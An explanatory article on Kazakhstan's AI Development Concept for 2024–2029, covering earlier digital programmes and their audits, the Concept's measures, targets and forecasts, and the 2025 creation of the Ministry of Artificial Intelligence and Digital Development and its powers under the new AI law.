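# Kazakhstan's AI Development Concept for 2024–2029 and its Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development

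## The digital programmes that came before the Concept, 2017–2024

The government of Kazakhstan approved the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence for 2024–2029 (the Concept) on 24 July 2024 by Resolution No. 592. The Concept has targets for each year and an action plan of 40 items. In September 2025 the president turned the ministry that had drafted it into a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. By then the state had been running digital programmes for more than two decades. The largest recent one, Digital Kazakhstan, also had yearly targets, and state auditors later checked its reported results against other data. Their findings help in judging how far to rely on such targets.

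In Kazakhstan's presidential system, the president sets the direction of policy through annual addresses, decrees and instructions to ministers. The government, under a prime minister, turns these into resolutions, and the ministries draft the plans, spend the money and report on the results. A November 2017 government resolution on the State Planning System sets out which kinds of plan the ministries may write. State programmes, which national projects replaced in 2021, ran for several years across many ministries and had target indicators, funding and a numbered list of measures. A concept covers one policy field and contains a vision, approaches, targets and an action plan. A national strategy, such as the June 2026 strategy on digitalisation and AI, takes effect by presidential decree.

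The Supreme Audit Chamber, called the Accounts Committee until late 2022, is a separate state body that audits the central budget. Its head reports to the president, and it also gives parliament an opinion on the government's yearly budget report, such as *Заключение Высшей аудиторской палаты к отчету Правительства Республики Казахстан* (2024).

### Digital Kazakhstan and its reported results

The government approved Digital Kazakhstan on 12 December 2017, by Resolution No. 827, to run from 2018 to 2022. The programme continued work dating back to at least 1997, when the president signed a decree on a "single information space" because agencies' computer systems did not work together and officials were collecting the same data repeatedly. Programmes from 2001 onwards dealt with national infrastructure, then electronic government, then a state cloud. This history comes from *«Цифрлық Қазақстан»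 мемлекеттік бағдарламасының іске асырылуын аралық бағалау* (2022), the Accounts Committee's interim evaluation of Digital Kazakhstan. The auditors could not establish what the earlier programmes had cost because the economy ministry held no figures and repeated state reorganisations had left gaps in the files.

The ministry in charge also kept changing. The Ministry of Information and Communications was responsible for drafting Digital Kazakhstan and for the programme's first year. By April 2019 the Ministry of Digital Development, Defence and Aerospace Industry had taken over. After a presidential decree of June 2019, it became the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry (the digital ministry). The Government of Kazakhstan's *О мерах по реализации Указа Президента Республики Казахстан* (2019) approved the new ministry's statute.

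Digital Kazakhstan aimed to speed up economic growth, raise the standard of living and move the country to a digital economy. Its 125 measures came under five headings: the digitisation of industries, the move to a "digital state", a "Digital Silk Road", human capital and an innovation ecosystem. For example, KazMunayGas, the state oil company, installed an "intelligent field" monitoring system, which the digital ministry credited with 773 extra tonnes of oil and a 33% saving of electricity at one field in 2018. In December 2020 the energy ministry held its first online auction of oil and gas rights, with signing bonuses totalling 61 billion tenge. Both examples appear in the Ministry of Digital Development's report on the first three years, *Отчет о реализации Государственной программы «Цифровой Казахстан» на 2018-2022 годы*.

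The programme cost 207.8 billion tenge between 2018 and 2021. The central budget supplied 82.7 billion of this, local budgets 29.9 billion and other sources 95.2 billion.

Dauren Abayev, then minister of information and communications, forecast 1.7–2.2 trillion tenge of added value by 2025 when he presented the draft programme to the government, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Effect of economy digitalization*. In February 2019, he put the economic effect so far at 218 billion tenge (then about $579 million), with more than 43,000 new jobs, according to The Astana Times' *Digital Kazakhstan measures increase labour productivity, reduce costs*. The same article reported that state bodies still had to create a uniform method for evaluating the programme's effects.

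According to the Accounts Committee, the ministry hired Zerde, the state's IT holding company, in 2018 to develop a method for estimating the programme's effect on the economy. Zerde proposed dropping the task from its contract and passing it to the economy ministry, which never developed one. The estimate of 218 billion tenge was therefore not based on an agreed method, and neither were any later estimates.

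The ministry could report progress on twelve target indicators. The table compares the ministry's figures for 2020 with those the auditors gave about a year later. Productivity growth is measured from 2016.

| Target indicator | Plan for 2020 | Ministry's report | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs created through digitalisation | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,300 |
| Productivity growth, mining | 22.7% | 20.6% (nine months) | 13.7% |
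| Productivity growth, transport and storage | 10.7% | −5.3% (nine months) | −10.4% |
| Productivity growth, farming, forestry and fishing | 44.8% | 28.5% (nine months) | 36.6% |
| Productivity growth, manufacturing | 30.3% | 17.9% (nine months) | 19.2% |
| Public services obtained electronically | 50% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Digital literacy of the population | 80% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The electronic services figure was a success to some extent, but the target was almost certain to be met. The Ministry of Digital Development had already reported 81.3% for 2018, against a plan of 30%, and the plan for 2020 was still only 50%. The ministry also assessed its own results generously. It recorded the 2020 indicator for investment in startups as achieved, although investment reached 12.5 billion tenge against a planned 15.2 billion.

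### The auditors' evaluation of 2022

The audit covered the period from 1 January 2018 to 1 November 2021. The auditors examined six organisations, including the digital ministry, Zerde, Astana Hub (the state-backed technology park for startups) and the e-government operator National Information Technologies. They reviewed accounts and contracts, and compared the ministry's reports with data from the statistics bureau and other agencies.

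For jobs, the figure was 1,300, against the 100,000 that the ministry had declared. The auditors said that the ministry's formula might be wrong, that the data it had sent to them and the economy ministry might be unreliable, or that digitalisation might be pushing people out of work in ways that official unemployment did not capture, but they did not choose between these explanations. The jobs indicator was the only one of the twelve for which the ministry's report named no data source.

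The productivity targets had a different fault. Mines and farms can become more productive for many reasons, and nobody had devised a way to isolate the contribution of digital technology. The programme missed the targets, but either result would have proved little about it. The ministry's indicator of public satisfaction with electronic services was 94.6% in 2020, but it was calculated from "likes" on the e-government portal. According to the statistics bureau, only 30.8% of people used the portal's services.

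Some of the auditors' own arithmetic is unsound. The statistics bureau had found that 76 of 974 large and medium-sized industrial firms, or 7.8%, used digital technology. The auditors divided that 76 by all 8,376 large and medium-sized firms in the country and concluded that the true share was 0.9%. This assumes that no firm outside the survey used digital technology, so 0.9% is at most a lower bound.

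Delivery was better than the indicators might suggest. Of the 125 measures, the responsible bodies completed 88 on time. Another 16 were partly complete and not yet due, 11 had missed their deadlines, and 10 had lapsed for reasons such as lack of money or changes in the law. The count of 88 should be treated with some caution, because for 110 of the measures the action plan required only "reporting information" as proof of completion, which meant an agency could close a measure by writing that it had completed it.

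Monitoring was weak throughout. The ministry had paid Zerde 300 million tenge to draft the programme and 278.3 million to monitor it, although both were the ministry's own duties. The figures that reached the government were sometimes badly wrong. Central budget spending on the programme in 2020 was 28.9 billion tenge, but the report to the government showed 14.3 billion. The ministry also had no reliable count of the state's information systems. Its register listed 339, while Zerde counted 640.

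The auditors examined 76.95 billion tenge and found violations worth 14.1 billion: 6.1 billion in inefficient use of money and assets, 4.3 billion in poor planning, 2.8 billion in financial violations, and 0.9 billion in economic losses and forgone income. These figures don't show what share of Digital Kazakhstan's money was wasted, because the audit also covered the general management of state IT assets and didn't cover most of the programme's 207.8 billion tenge.

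Zerde was one of two organisations with especially poor audit results. It was supposed to take part in 23 measures, but the auditors could confirm its involvement in only three. It had lost 7 billion tenge since 2016 and covered the losses with dividends from its subsidiaries. The auditors asked the government to consider whether the company should continue to exist.

Astana Hub, which later received several of the Concept's tasks, offered its members tax exemptions meant for innovative firms. Cryptocurrency miners had also joined, and the auditors estimated that five of them had received 8.5 billion tenge in tax relief. Of the park's 574 members, 425 had no sales income in 2019–2021. The auditors took this as a sign of weak demand for the projects, though some of these members were probably young startups, for which having no sales is normal.

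### The president's criticism and a later audit

On 28 June 2022 Bagdat Mussin, the minister of digital development, told the cabinet that 93% of public services were available online (Government of Kazakhstan, 2022). Sixteen days later, at an expanded government session, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the progress of digitalisation slow and unsatisfactory. He referred to the auditors' criticism of Zerde, ordered that its work improve, and told Mussin, "you are working unsatisfactorily, you are letting the Prime Minister down" (Orda.kz, *Ahead of Canada, Belgium, Italy*, 2023). He also told Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov, who supervised digitalisation, to pay the matter the utmost attention (Kazinform, *President not happy with pace of digitalization in Kazakhstan*).

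The cabinet met the next day to discuss the president's instructions. Mussin conceded problems in some areas, including geological data, healthcare and land, and promised that the ministry would take control of the technical side, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Bagdat Mussin reported on implementation of Kaz-Nedra project*. Under Digital Kazakhstan, the government was due to have a national data bank of mineral resources by July 2021. The project missed that date amid a dispute with the contractor, and officials moved the deadline to July 2022, the same month as Tokayev's rebuke. The government later launched Kaz-Nedra, a platform for mining and oil companies, in test mode. Mussin was still minister in January 2023.

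In the programmes' favour, Kazakhstan ranked 28th of 193 countries in the United Nations e-government ranking in 2022, ahead of Canada and Italy. However, the ranking measures the state's readiness to provide services online, while Tokayev's complaint was about projects that ministries had promised and not finished.

Smailov later became chair of the Supreme Audit Chamber, which audited the digital ministry again and published its results around the turn of 2025. Loginov, in *Billions Lost in Digital Development Programs, Audit Reveals*, put the total sum wasted at 46.5 billion tenge, with financial violations of 1.1 billion and poor planning of 2.2 billion. The figure does not belong to any one programme. The cases behind it run from 2015 to 2024 and mostly concern support for innovation:

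- In 2016–2017 the state allocated 4.9 billion tenge to five technology centres and a venture fund. Three of the centres proved ineffective.
- In 2018–2020, during Digital Kazakhstan, 95 startups received 987 million tenge. Of these firms 32 later went into liquidation and more than 20 were inactive.
- Between 2015 and 2024 the Innovation Technology Park received 41 billion tenge from mining and oil companies and spent 14.8 billion of it on business tasks without scientific effect.

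A high failure rate among startups does not prove that the money was badly spent, but the findings on government systems are harder to excuse. The auditors found 115 systems that had been in test mode for more than a year, and 85% of 34 systems at National Information Technologies ran on outdated code. The sums are modest compared with the total for all the Chamber's work. El.kz's *Kazakh President receives head of Supreme Audit Chamber* (2025) put the violations found across the Chamber's 27 audits in 2024 at 862 billion tenge.

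### From digital policy to AI policy

The government began to replace Digital Kazakhstan before the programme's five years were up. On 12 October 2021 it approved a national project called "Technological breakthrough through digitalisation, science and innovation", and officials moved unfinished work into it, including the geological data bank and a scheme for "smart cities". The auditors pointed out that the new project's timetable again contained no measurable proof that a measure was complete. In September 2023 the government repealed the project with effect from 1 January 2024, according to the official note on the Government of Kazakhstan's *Об утверждении национального проекта "Технологический рывок за счет цифровизации, науки и инноваций"* (2021).

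By then a longer plan was in force, the Concept for digital transformation, the development of the information and communication technology industry and cybersecurity for 2023–2029. The government had approved it on 28 March 2023 by Resolution No. 269. Mussin had again made large promises for the draft. Nine in ten public services would take no more than five minutes, the country would train more than 250,000 IT specialists, and exports of IT products and services would reach $1.5 billion, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *The share of "state services in 5 minutes" to reach 90%*.

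AI had played only a small part in these programmes. Under Digital Kazakhstan, National Information Technologies added a chatbot to the e-government portal, but it never built a planned centre for big data analysis, and the auditors concluded that there had been no need for one. The 2023 document went further and provided for a national AI system built on Smart Data Ukimet, the government's central store of data from state information systems, so that officials could use the data for forecasts and decisions.

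The 2023 document still covered the IT sector as a whole. The Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024), a Japanese translation of the AI Concept, gives this as the reason for a separate document. It describes the new text as a supplement to the 2023 one, setting out what AI in particular would need over the following five years. The 2023 document therefore stayed in force, and two plans with the same end date now covered AI.

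The Concept dates Kazakhstan's entry into the international competition over AI to 2023, when Tokayev spoke about AI's importance for economic growth at Digital Bridge, a technology forum in Astana. The formal order came a few months later, at an expanded government session that Tokayev attended on 7 February 2024. The Concept cites item 1.37 of the session's minutes as one of its legal grounds. On 27 April 2024, by Resolution No. 342, the government set up a Committee for AI and Innovation Development inside the digital ministry, whose main task was to form and carry out state policy on AI. The Concept followed less than three months later.

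## What the 2024 Concept says and what it promised

The cabinet adopted the Concept on 16 July 2024, according to Interfax's *Kazakh govt adopts AI Development Concept until 2029* (2024). The digital ministry presented it three days later at a press briefing described by ISSAI (2024), the AI institute at Nazarbayev University in Astana. The document took legal force only on 24 July, when Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov signed the resolution approving it.

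The resolution requires the digital ministry to supervise the work and report on progress by 1 February each year. A draft, the Government of Kazakhstan's *Об утверждении Концепции развития искусственного интеллекта на 2024*, would have required every responsible body to report under the general rules of the State Planning System. The final text mentions only the ministry's annual report. The ministry would therefore be reporting on its own work, as it was when it credited Digital Kazakhstan with 100,000 jobs.

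### The starting point in 2024

The Concept opens with Kazakhstan's place in the Government AI Readiness Index, in which the British firm Oxford Insights scores how prepared governments are to use AI. Kazakhstan came 72nd of 193 countries in 2023. It scored well on digital capacity (76%) and data availability (74%), according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's readiness to introduce AI into economic structures is assessed as high*. Its weak points were infrastructure, innovation, the maturity of its technology sector, skilled people and "vision". Zhaslan Madiyev, by then the digital minister, explained that "vision" depends on whether a country has an AI strategy document. Publishing the Concept would therefore improve the score even if it was never carried out.

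Central state bodies had registered 183 information systems. Smart Data Ukimet drew on 93 databases, which Madiyev said belonged to banks, universities and private companies as well as the state. Officials had digitised 81% of the data in education and 59% in both finance and social security, but only 33% in energy, 13% in business and 2% in science. Much of the existing data was of poor quality or duplicated other records.

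The Concept identified access to computing power as the greatest barrier. Startups and smaller firms could not afford the chips needed to train models, so they often rented them abroad or bought foreign services. Five universities and institutes had supercomputers of 10 to 25 teraflops each, about 72 in total (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). Al-Farabi Kazakh National University had ordered one of 1,938 teraflops. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Consortium of leading universities of Kazakhstan develops KazLLM's modern language model*, the science minister, Sayasat Nurbek, expected it to arrive from Chinese partners that autumn.

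Nurbek also counted 2,196 students on AI degree programmes at 17 universities, only 23 of them doctoral students. Scientists in Kazakhstan published 191 AI papers in Web of Science between 2018 and 2022, about 38 a year, and national spending on research remained below the planned 1% of GDP. The law had no direct definition of AI, no ethical standards for its use and no rules on who was liable when it caused harm.

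### The six directions

The Concept groups its 40 measures under six directions: data, infrastructure, human capital, research, legal regulation and acceleration programmes.

Under the Concept, state bodies would anonymise their records and turn them into datasets for training AI models. Smart Data Ukimet would supply much of the material, and a central portal or store would give developers and academics access to it. The ministry would write guidelines on data management by December 2025, and the operators of information systems in each industry would then write their own rules for collecting, cleaning, storing and auditing data. These measures can't produce training data from records that are still on paper, so the 2% figure for science matters more than the number of systems connected.

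The state would install a supercomputer and lease time on it to developers, academics and firms in priority industries, and eventually to neighbouring countries. Bektenov told the finance ministry to simplify the leasing procedure, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Concept for Artificial Intelligence Development for 2024-2029 adopted by Government*. The supercomputer's first phase was due in July 2025, a data centre in December 2025 and the second phase in December 2026. Initial capacity would be one exaflop, or a million teraflops. The jump from 72 teraflops is probably smaller than it looks, because chipmakers usually rate AI hardware on low-precision arithmetic, while universities rate their supercomputers on higher-precision arithmetic.

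The National AI Platform would connect the data with the computing power. President Tokayev said in 2023 that the platform would start in 2024 and combine data from the state and large businesses, according to Astana Hub's *The head of state took part in the international forum Digital Bridge*. The Concept places it on top of Smart Data Ukimet. A startup, ministry or laboratory would log in, find datasets, computing power and software tools in one place, and use them to build, train and run a model. However, none of the 40 measures is to build the platform, although one target indicator counts the products that users develop on it. The four infrastructure measures cover only the supercomputer, the data centre and backup equipment.

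The human capital direction is the largest, with 14 measures. A new AI centre in Astana's Nur Alem building would run programmes for students and startups and promote a national idea called "Generative Nation". Schools would teach the basics of AI, civil servants would take introductory courses, and 15% of the vouchers in Tech Orda, a state scheme that pays for training at private IT schools, would go to AI courses. The ministry also wanted programming schools without teachers, where students learn from one another through projects. The regional centres and programming schools would train up to 25,000 AI specialists in five years, but the same passage gives a target of 1,000 a year, which adds up to only 5,000 over that period.

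The main research project was KazLLM, a large language model for Kazakh. Such models learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing writing, and much less of it exists in Kazakh than in English or Russian. The Concept argued that computer vision works much the same in any country, while products that handle text depend on the language. ISSAI already had a translation system, Tilmash, covering Kazakh, Russian, English, Turkish, Tatar and Uzbek.

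Six institutions, including Nazarbayev University, Satbayev University and the state language centre Til-Qazyna, formed a consortium to collect text for KazLLM. They and other state bodies were to send the text to Smart Data Ukimet. Developers were to train a first prototype in the third quarter of 2024 using OLMo, an openly available language model, and a larger version in the fourth. The Government of Kazakhstan gives the sizes of the two versions as 7 billion and 13 billion "tokens", the fragments into which a model splits text. The figures are more likely to be parameter counts (parameters are the adjustable values inside a model), since 7 and 13 billion are common model sizes but would be very little training text.

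The KazLLM prototype needed four machines with a combined 128 petaflops, and the larger version needed twelve machines. The state's supercomputer was not due until July 2025, seven months after the deadline for putting KazLLM into service, so the developers trained the model on rented cloud computers. Text collection was to continue until 2026, which suggests that the Concept treated the 2024 model as a first version.

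The Concept's legal direction provides for an AI law by December 2025, ethical and technical standards, and an advisory council. The Concept also requires content made with AI to be labeled. Madiyev said the AI law would also classify AI systems and set out state support, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Focuses on Precision AI Development with New Law and Committee*.

The acceleration programmes would find uses for AI inside the state and match them with developers, a process the Concept calls a "funnel". Ministries would regularly list tasks that AI might help with, and officials would compare the lists with successful projects at home and abroad. Astana Hub would then run the chosen ideas through its accelerator, a short programme of support for young companies, and the state would test the results in pilot projects. This would give developers a likely customer from the start,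 which many members of Astana Hub had lacked under Digital Kazakhstan.

### Principles and risks

Nine principles apply to the whole document. Under these principles, AI should supplement people, not replace them. Humans should rank above AI in any chain of delegated authority and be able to correct what a system does. Users must also monitor AI's work constantly and judge it critically. Other principles cover explainable algorithms, equal treatment, data security and equal access to AI education.

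The Concept's approach to regulation is "technology first, regulation later". It argues that light rules give a country a technological advantage and that other governments were also tightening theirs in stages. However, it says lawmakers must respond quickly if ethical conflicts arise or experience shows that rules are needed. Human oversight was a principle of government policy from July 2024, but the AI law that could make it binding on companies was not due for another 17 months.

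Two of the principles are also hard to reconcile. Under the principle of responsibility, nobody may put efficiency above human values, but under the principle of pragmatism, people deciding whether to develop or use AI should rely above all on economic expediency. The Concept has no rule for cases where the two conflict, such as when a cheap system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another.

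The drafters listed six risks to the plan and a response to each:

- Lack of money could delay the work. The response is to combine private investment, grants and state subsidies.
- The country could have too few specialists. It would train more and invite others from abroad.
- Specialists could emigrate because pay at home is uncompetitive. Better working conditions and careers should keep them.
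- Technology could become obsolete quickly. Research and pilot tests before full adoption should reduce the damage.
- Government bodies could fail to work together. Joint teams and a clear division of duties should prevent this.
- The law could contain gaps or contradictions. Legal monitoring and amendments should remove them.

All six risks concern carrying out the plan, not harm that AI might do. The risk of a funding shortfall is also hard to assess, because for each measure the action plan lists a deadline, a form of proof and the responsible bodies, but no cost.

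The Concept's passage on safety covers errors, biased data, privacy and lost jobs. Measure 37 also provides for "an action plan on the risks of creating artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI able to match people at most kinds of mental work. A plan is due every year from the digital ministry, the defence ministry, the Agency for Strategic Planning and Reforms and the National Security Committee, the country's main intelligence service.

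Few national AI plans of the time had such a measure. But the Concept does not define artificial general intelligence or specify which risks the plan should cover, such as accidents, loss of human control, foreign weapons or mass unemployment. The choice of bodies suggests that the Concept treats the issue mainly as one of national security. Neither the science ministry nor any research institute is on the list, so the four bodies would have to find technical expertise elsewhere.

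### Forecast gains by industry

The Concept's economic case relies largely on calculations by the consultancy Axellect. They cover five sectors, with examples of what AI might do in each.

| Sector | Possible extra GDP a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 460 billion tenge | Drilling costs fall 10%, oil output rises 5% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 233 billion tenge | Call centres need 90% fewer staff |
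| Health and social care | 146 billion tenge | General physicians' workload falls 23% |
| Mining | 94 billion tenge | Extraction becomes 30% more efficient |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 28 billion tenge | Crop yields rise 50% |

The total is 961 billion tenge a year. The Concept gives no base year for these figures, no assumption about how many firms would adopt AI and no estimate of what adoption would cost them. Some of the examples also do not match the totals. The entry for manufacturing uses oil wells as its example, citing savings at BP and Chevron. Kazakhstan's farms produce several trillion tenge worth of output a year, so a 50% rise in yields nationwide would be worth far more than 28 billion. The yield figure probably comes from a few successful projects.

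The forecasts also had little visible influence on the priorities. The Concept prioritizes public administration, farming and the natural monopolies in oil and gas, mining, energy, transport, logistics and water. Trade and healthcare, which have the second and third largest forecast gains, are not on the list. The state can direct its own agencies and the big monopolies more easily than thousands of shops, which may explain the choice better than the forecasts do.

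### What the target indicators measure

The Concept has eight target indicators. The first is a running total.

| | Target indicator | First value | 2029 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Datasets collected | 20 (2024) | 120 |
| 2 | AI products developed on the National AI Platform | 5 (2025) | 25 |
| 3 | Universities and colleges with an AI curriculum or subject | 5% (2024) | 60% |
| 4 | Public awareness of products and technologies developed with AI | 5% (2024) | 60% |
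| 5 | Papers published in academic journals | 30 (2024) | 200 |
| 6 | AI patents | 1 (2024) | 20 |
| 7 | Successful companies as a share of AI startups | 1% (2024) | 25% |
| 8 | AI products introduced in the economy through acceleration | 5 (2025) | 25 |

The Concept's action plan is stricter than Digital Kazakhstan's in one respect. The earlier programme let agencies close most measures by reporting on them. In the Concept, only nine of the 40 measures require only information or a report. For the rest, the responsible bodies must produce something an auditor could inspect, such as a law, a dataset or a certificate that a machine is running.

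The indicators are weaker. University teaching and public awareness have the same yearly values for 2024 to 2029 (5, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%), although the two have little to do with each other. The two product indicators also match each other. Separate studies of each subject would be unlikely to produce such figures, and the drafters seem to have chosen round numbers.

Some of the targets were easy. Scientists in Kazakhstan had published about 38 AI papers a year in Web of Science before the Concept, but the target for 2024 was 30. The 2029 target of 200 is much harder, unless officials also count papers in local journals, which the indicator allows because it doesn't specify a database. A university can satisfy the third indicator by teaching a single AI subject. A small spreadsheet would count as much toward the dataset target as a national archive of medical scans.

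Bektenov promised that the number of products using AI would grow fivefold by 2029. The matching indicators rise from five products to 25, so they don't describe growth across the whole economy. It is unclear whether 25 is a running total or the number for 2029 alone. *Representatives of the MDDIAI RK spoke about the Concept of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the digital ministry's press service, describes the goal as at least 25 products a year. The state would introduce 75 products between 2025 and 2029 if each value covers one year, but 25 if the values are running totals.

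Measured public awareness depends almost entirely on the survey question, such as whether people have heard of AI, can name a product that uses it, or understand how it works. The Concept contains no survey, question or baseline. A starting value of 5% would make sense only for a fairly demanding question, given that 94% of people aged 6 to 74 were using the internet in 2022. The ministry could later meet the target by asking an easier question. This is a practical concern because the ministry calculated Digital Kazakhstan's satisfaction score from "likes".

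The startup indicator defines success as a high market value but gives no threshold. Most startups have no share price, so officials would have to rely on the value that investors agreed at the last funding round, which companies often keep private. The indicator is a percentage, and two measures that aim to bring more AI startups into Astana Hub would lower it until the new startups became valuable. The action plan also attaches this indicator to the legal direction, so the AI law and the plan on artificial general intelligence are formally measured by the market value of startups.

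### The export target and the rankings

The Concept covers exports in a separate list of results expected by 2029. The baseline is $546.7 million for 2023, which includes all foreign sales by Kazakhstan's IT companies, such as games, online services and custom software. Astana Hub's members earned $315.4 million of it, and the largest market was the United States, at $118.7 million. The Concept concludes that the country has very high potential to export AI but does not give AI's share of the total.

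The Concept forecasts that IT exports will rise from $700 million in 2024 to $1.8 billion in 2029. The Japanese translation labels these figures as exports of AI services, but they must refer to IT as a whole, because the 2024 value is 28% above the baseline for all IT exports and Astana Hub put exports of IT services at $306 million for the first half of that year. The Concept forecasts exports of AI products separately, at 10% of those totals, or $70 million in 2024 and $180 million in 2029.

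AI's share of IT exports stays at exactly 10% in every year, so AI exports would grow no faster than other IT exports. That is an odd forecast for a plan meant to make AI a driver of growth. If officials calculate the results in the same way, reported AI exports will rise whenever a games studio sells more abroad, even if its games use no AI. To measure the real figure, officials would need a definition of an AI product and sales records from each company, and the Concept provides for neither.

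Officials also cited IT export figures that differed from the Concept's. Tokayev had asked for $1 billion by 2026, which the Concept forecasts for 2025. At the session of 16 July, Madiyev said the ministry was aiming for $5 billion by 2029, nearly three times the figure in the Concept the cabinet was considering. He also promised five "unicorns" (startups worth at least $1 billion each) and AI training for five million people, neither of which is among the Concept's targets.

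The remaining expected results are rankings in the Oxford Insights index. Kazakhstan was to rise at least one place a year in the categories for data access, infrastructure, human capital, and vision together with governance and ethics. Its rank also depends on how other countries score, and Oxford Insights can change its method. By the 2025 edition, the categories included policy capacity, public sector adoption and resilience, as Usmanova reported in *Kazakhstan advances in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2025). Data access, vision and human capital were no longer categories, so the government could not check those goals as written.

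## The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development

President Tokayev announced the new ministry on 8 September 2025 in his annual address, which the newspaper *Liter* printed the next day. He argued that joining "the new technological order" meant restructuring the whole system of public administration and making it more transparent, efficient and human-centred. He wanted to form the AI ministry from the existing digital ministry and have a specialist with the rank of deputy prime minister head it, according to Fergana's *Kazakhstan Establishes Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development*.

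He also called the matter urgent, saying that AI was already influencing people's views and behaviour, especially among the young, and that Kazakhstan had no alternative but to adapt. He set the goal of a "fully-fledged digital country" within three years, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan to Establish Ministry for AI Development* (2025). In the same speech he called for a state reserve of crypto assets and faster work on a Digital Code, a general law on digitalisation.

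Tokayev signed Decree No. 997, which created the ministry, on 18 September. The decree moved innovation policy to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education and divided the old ministry's rights and obligations between the two successors by function. The Presidential Administration, the president's staff, was to oversee the change, according to Tengrinews' *New ministry established in Kazakhstan* (2025). The government approved the new ministry's statute on 9 October by Resolution No. 846. Fergana noted that the United Arab Emirates had already given AI a place in its cabinet in 2017.

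### What changed from the old ministry

| | Digital ministry | AI ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Minister | Minister and deputy prime minister |
| Innovation policy | Main responsibility | Formally moved to the science ministry, but some functions remain |
| Space | Aerospace Committee | Aerospace Committee |
| Telecoms, information security, public services | One committee each | The same three committees |
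| AI | Committee for AI and Innovation Development, from 2024 | Digital Assets and Breakthrough Technologies Committee |

Little changed below the minister. The Telecommunications Committee, which appeared to be new in October 2025, had existed under the old ministry and was continuing its work, the ministry's press service said, according to Kupbayeva in *Kazakhstan forms new Committee under AI and Digital Development Ministry*. The Aerospace Committee also stayed, although "aerospace" was dropped from the ministry's name. Under the 2019 statute, the old ministry's space duties included coordinating Russia's lease of the Baikonur launch site and setting the rules for choosing cosmonauts. The AI ministry has presumably inherited these duties with the committee.

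The main change to the ministry's duties was the transfer of innovation policy out of the ministry, which was only partial. The ministry still coordinates Astana Hub, writes its rules and approves the membership of its governing committee. It also sets the procedure for deciding which Astana Hub members qualify for a 100% cut in corporate income tax on certain IT services, the kind of relief that crypto miners had used under Digital Kazakhstan. On 25 December 2025, three months after innovation policy had officially left the ministry, the government amended the new statute by Resolution No. 1143, adding two innovation functions: writing rules for monitoring the national innovation system and deciding how organisations join the "innovation cluster".

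The statute covers much more than AI. It numbers the ministry's functions up to at least 421, which is to check that the national postal operator follows anti-money-laundering rules when it provides postal services. The ministry also helps plan the state's reserves for wartime mobilisation. Its Digital Assets and Breakthrough Technologies Committee licenses crypto miners and issues permits for some digital assets.

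Kazakhstan's Digital Assets and Breakthrough Technologies Committee appears to be the successor to the AI committee of 2024. According to its web page, which still carries the old ministry's name, it is responsible for the "development and regulation" of AI, along with innovation, electronics and digital assets. None of the five committees now has AI in its name. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development also omits AI from the one-sentence description of its duties, which lists aerospace, maps, personal data, telecoms and public services. This may be due to poor upkeep more than policy, since the same page still lists Digital Kazakhstan among current projects.

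The website also links to the bodies that do much of the ministry's work, including Astana Hub, National Information Technologies, the state corporation Government for Citizens and a national centre for geodesy and spatial data. The ministry lists its leaders as the minister, a first vice-minister, four vice-ministers and a head of apparatus.

The decree required the government to redistribute existing posts among state bodies, which suggests that the ministry began with most of its predecessor's staff. The announcements included neither a staff total nor a budget, so it is unclear whether the change brought any additional funding.

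The minister's rank may matter more than the structure. In March 2026 Tokayev complained that agencies' systems were still not integrated, although more than 90% of public services were online (Usmanova, 2026, *Kazakhstan's president orders acceleration of state digitalization*). The 1997 decree on a "single information space" had addressed the same problem. A deputy prime minister has more authority to insist that ministries open their databases than an ordinary minister, who has to persuade colleagues of equal rank. However, Prime Minister Smailov had supervised digitalisation himself in 2022, and Tokayev still found the results unsatisfactory.

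### Zhaslan Madiyev

Tokayev gave the post to Zhaslan Madiyev, the serving digital minister, on 29 September 2025. Madiyev, born in 1983, began his career as a bond trader at Morgan Stanley in London and later held posts at the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, the state development bank and the central bank. He was deputy head of the Agency for Strategic Planning and Reforms from 2020 to 2022 and first deputy digital minister in 2022, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Zhaslan Madiyev*.

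He then left government to run Binance Kazakhstan, the local branch of the cryptocurrency exchange. Tokayev brought him back as digital minister on 6 May 2024, six days after Bagdat Mussin's removal, according to Interfax's *New Kazakh minister of digital development, innovation and aerospace industry appointed*. The government approved the Concept eleven weeks later, so work on it had probably begun under Mussin, but Madiyev presented it in public and has been responsible for carrying it out since. He was reappointed on 3 September 2026.

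Madiyev's experience should help him attract private investment in computing, which is one part of his job. He is also a former crypto executive heading the ministry that supervises digital assets. Moves from industry to government are common in small, specialised fields, and his does not show that he has favoured anyone, but it is a reason for the ministry to publish its licensing decisions in detail.

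### What the AI law allows the ministry to do

Tokayev signed the AI law on 17 November 2025, and it came into force on 18 January 2026, according to EY (2025). It gives most of the state's powers over AI to an "authorized body", which Legal 500, a legal directory, identifies as the AI ministry. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry has general powers to make policy, write regulations and supervise. It also has several specific ones:

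- It approves the criteria for deciding which software counts as an AI system.
- It lists the documents that owners of AI systems must keep.
- It sets the terms on which people and firms develop products on the National AI Platform.
- It writes the rules for access to the platform operator's computing power and decides which groups have priority.
- Other state bodies need its agreement before they work on AI with foreign governments, international organisations or companies.

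The first power may be the broadest. The law defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results at least comparable to a person's. This could cover a lot of ordinary software, so the ministry's criteria will largely decide which companies the law applies to. The cabinet keeps the power to choose the platform's operator and to approve the list of priority industries for AI, which the ministry drafts.

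The ministry has less control over individual products. Owners classify their own systems as minimal, medium or high risk, and the law doesn't require the ministry to approve a classification before a system is used. The risk level depends on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped, so a credit-scoring system that never fails but treats one ethnic group unfairly could receive a low risk level, although another article of the law forbids discrimination.

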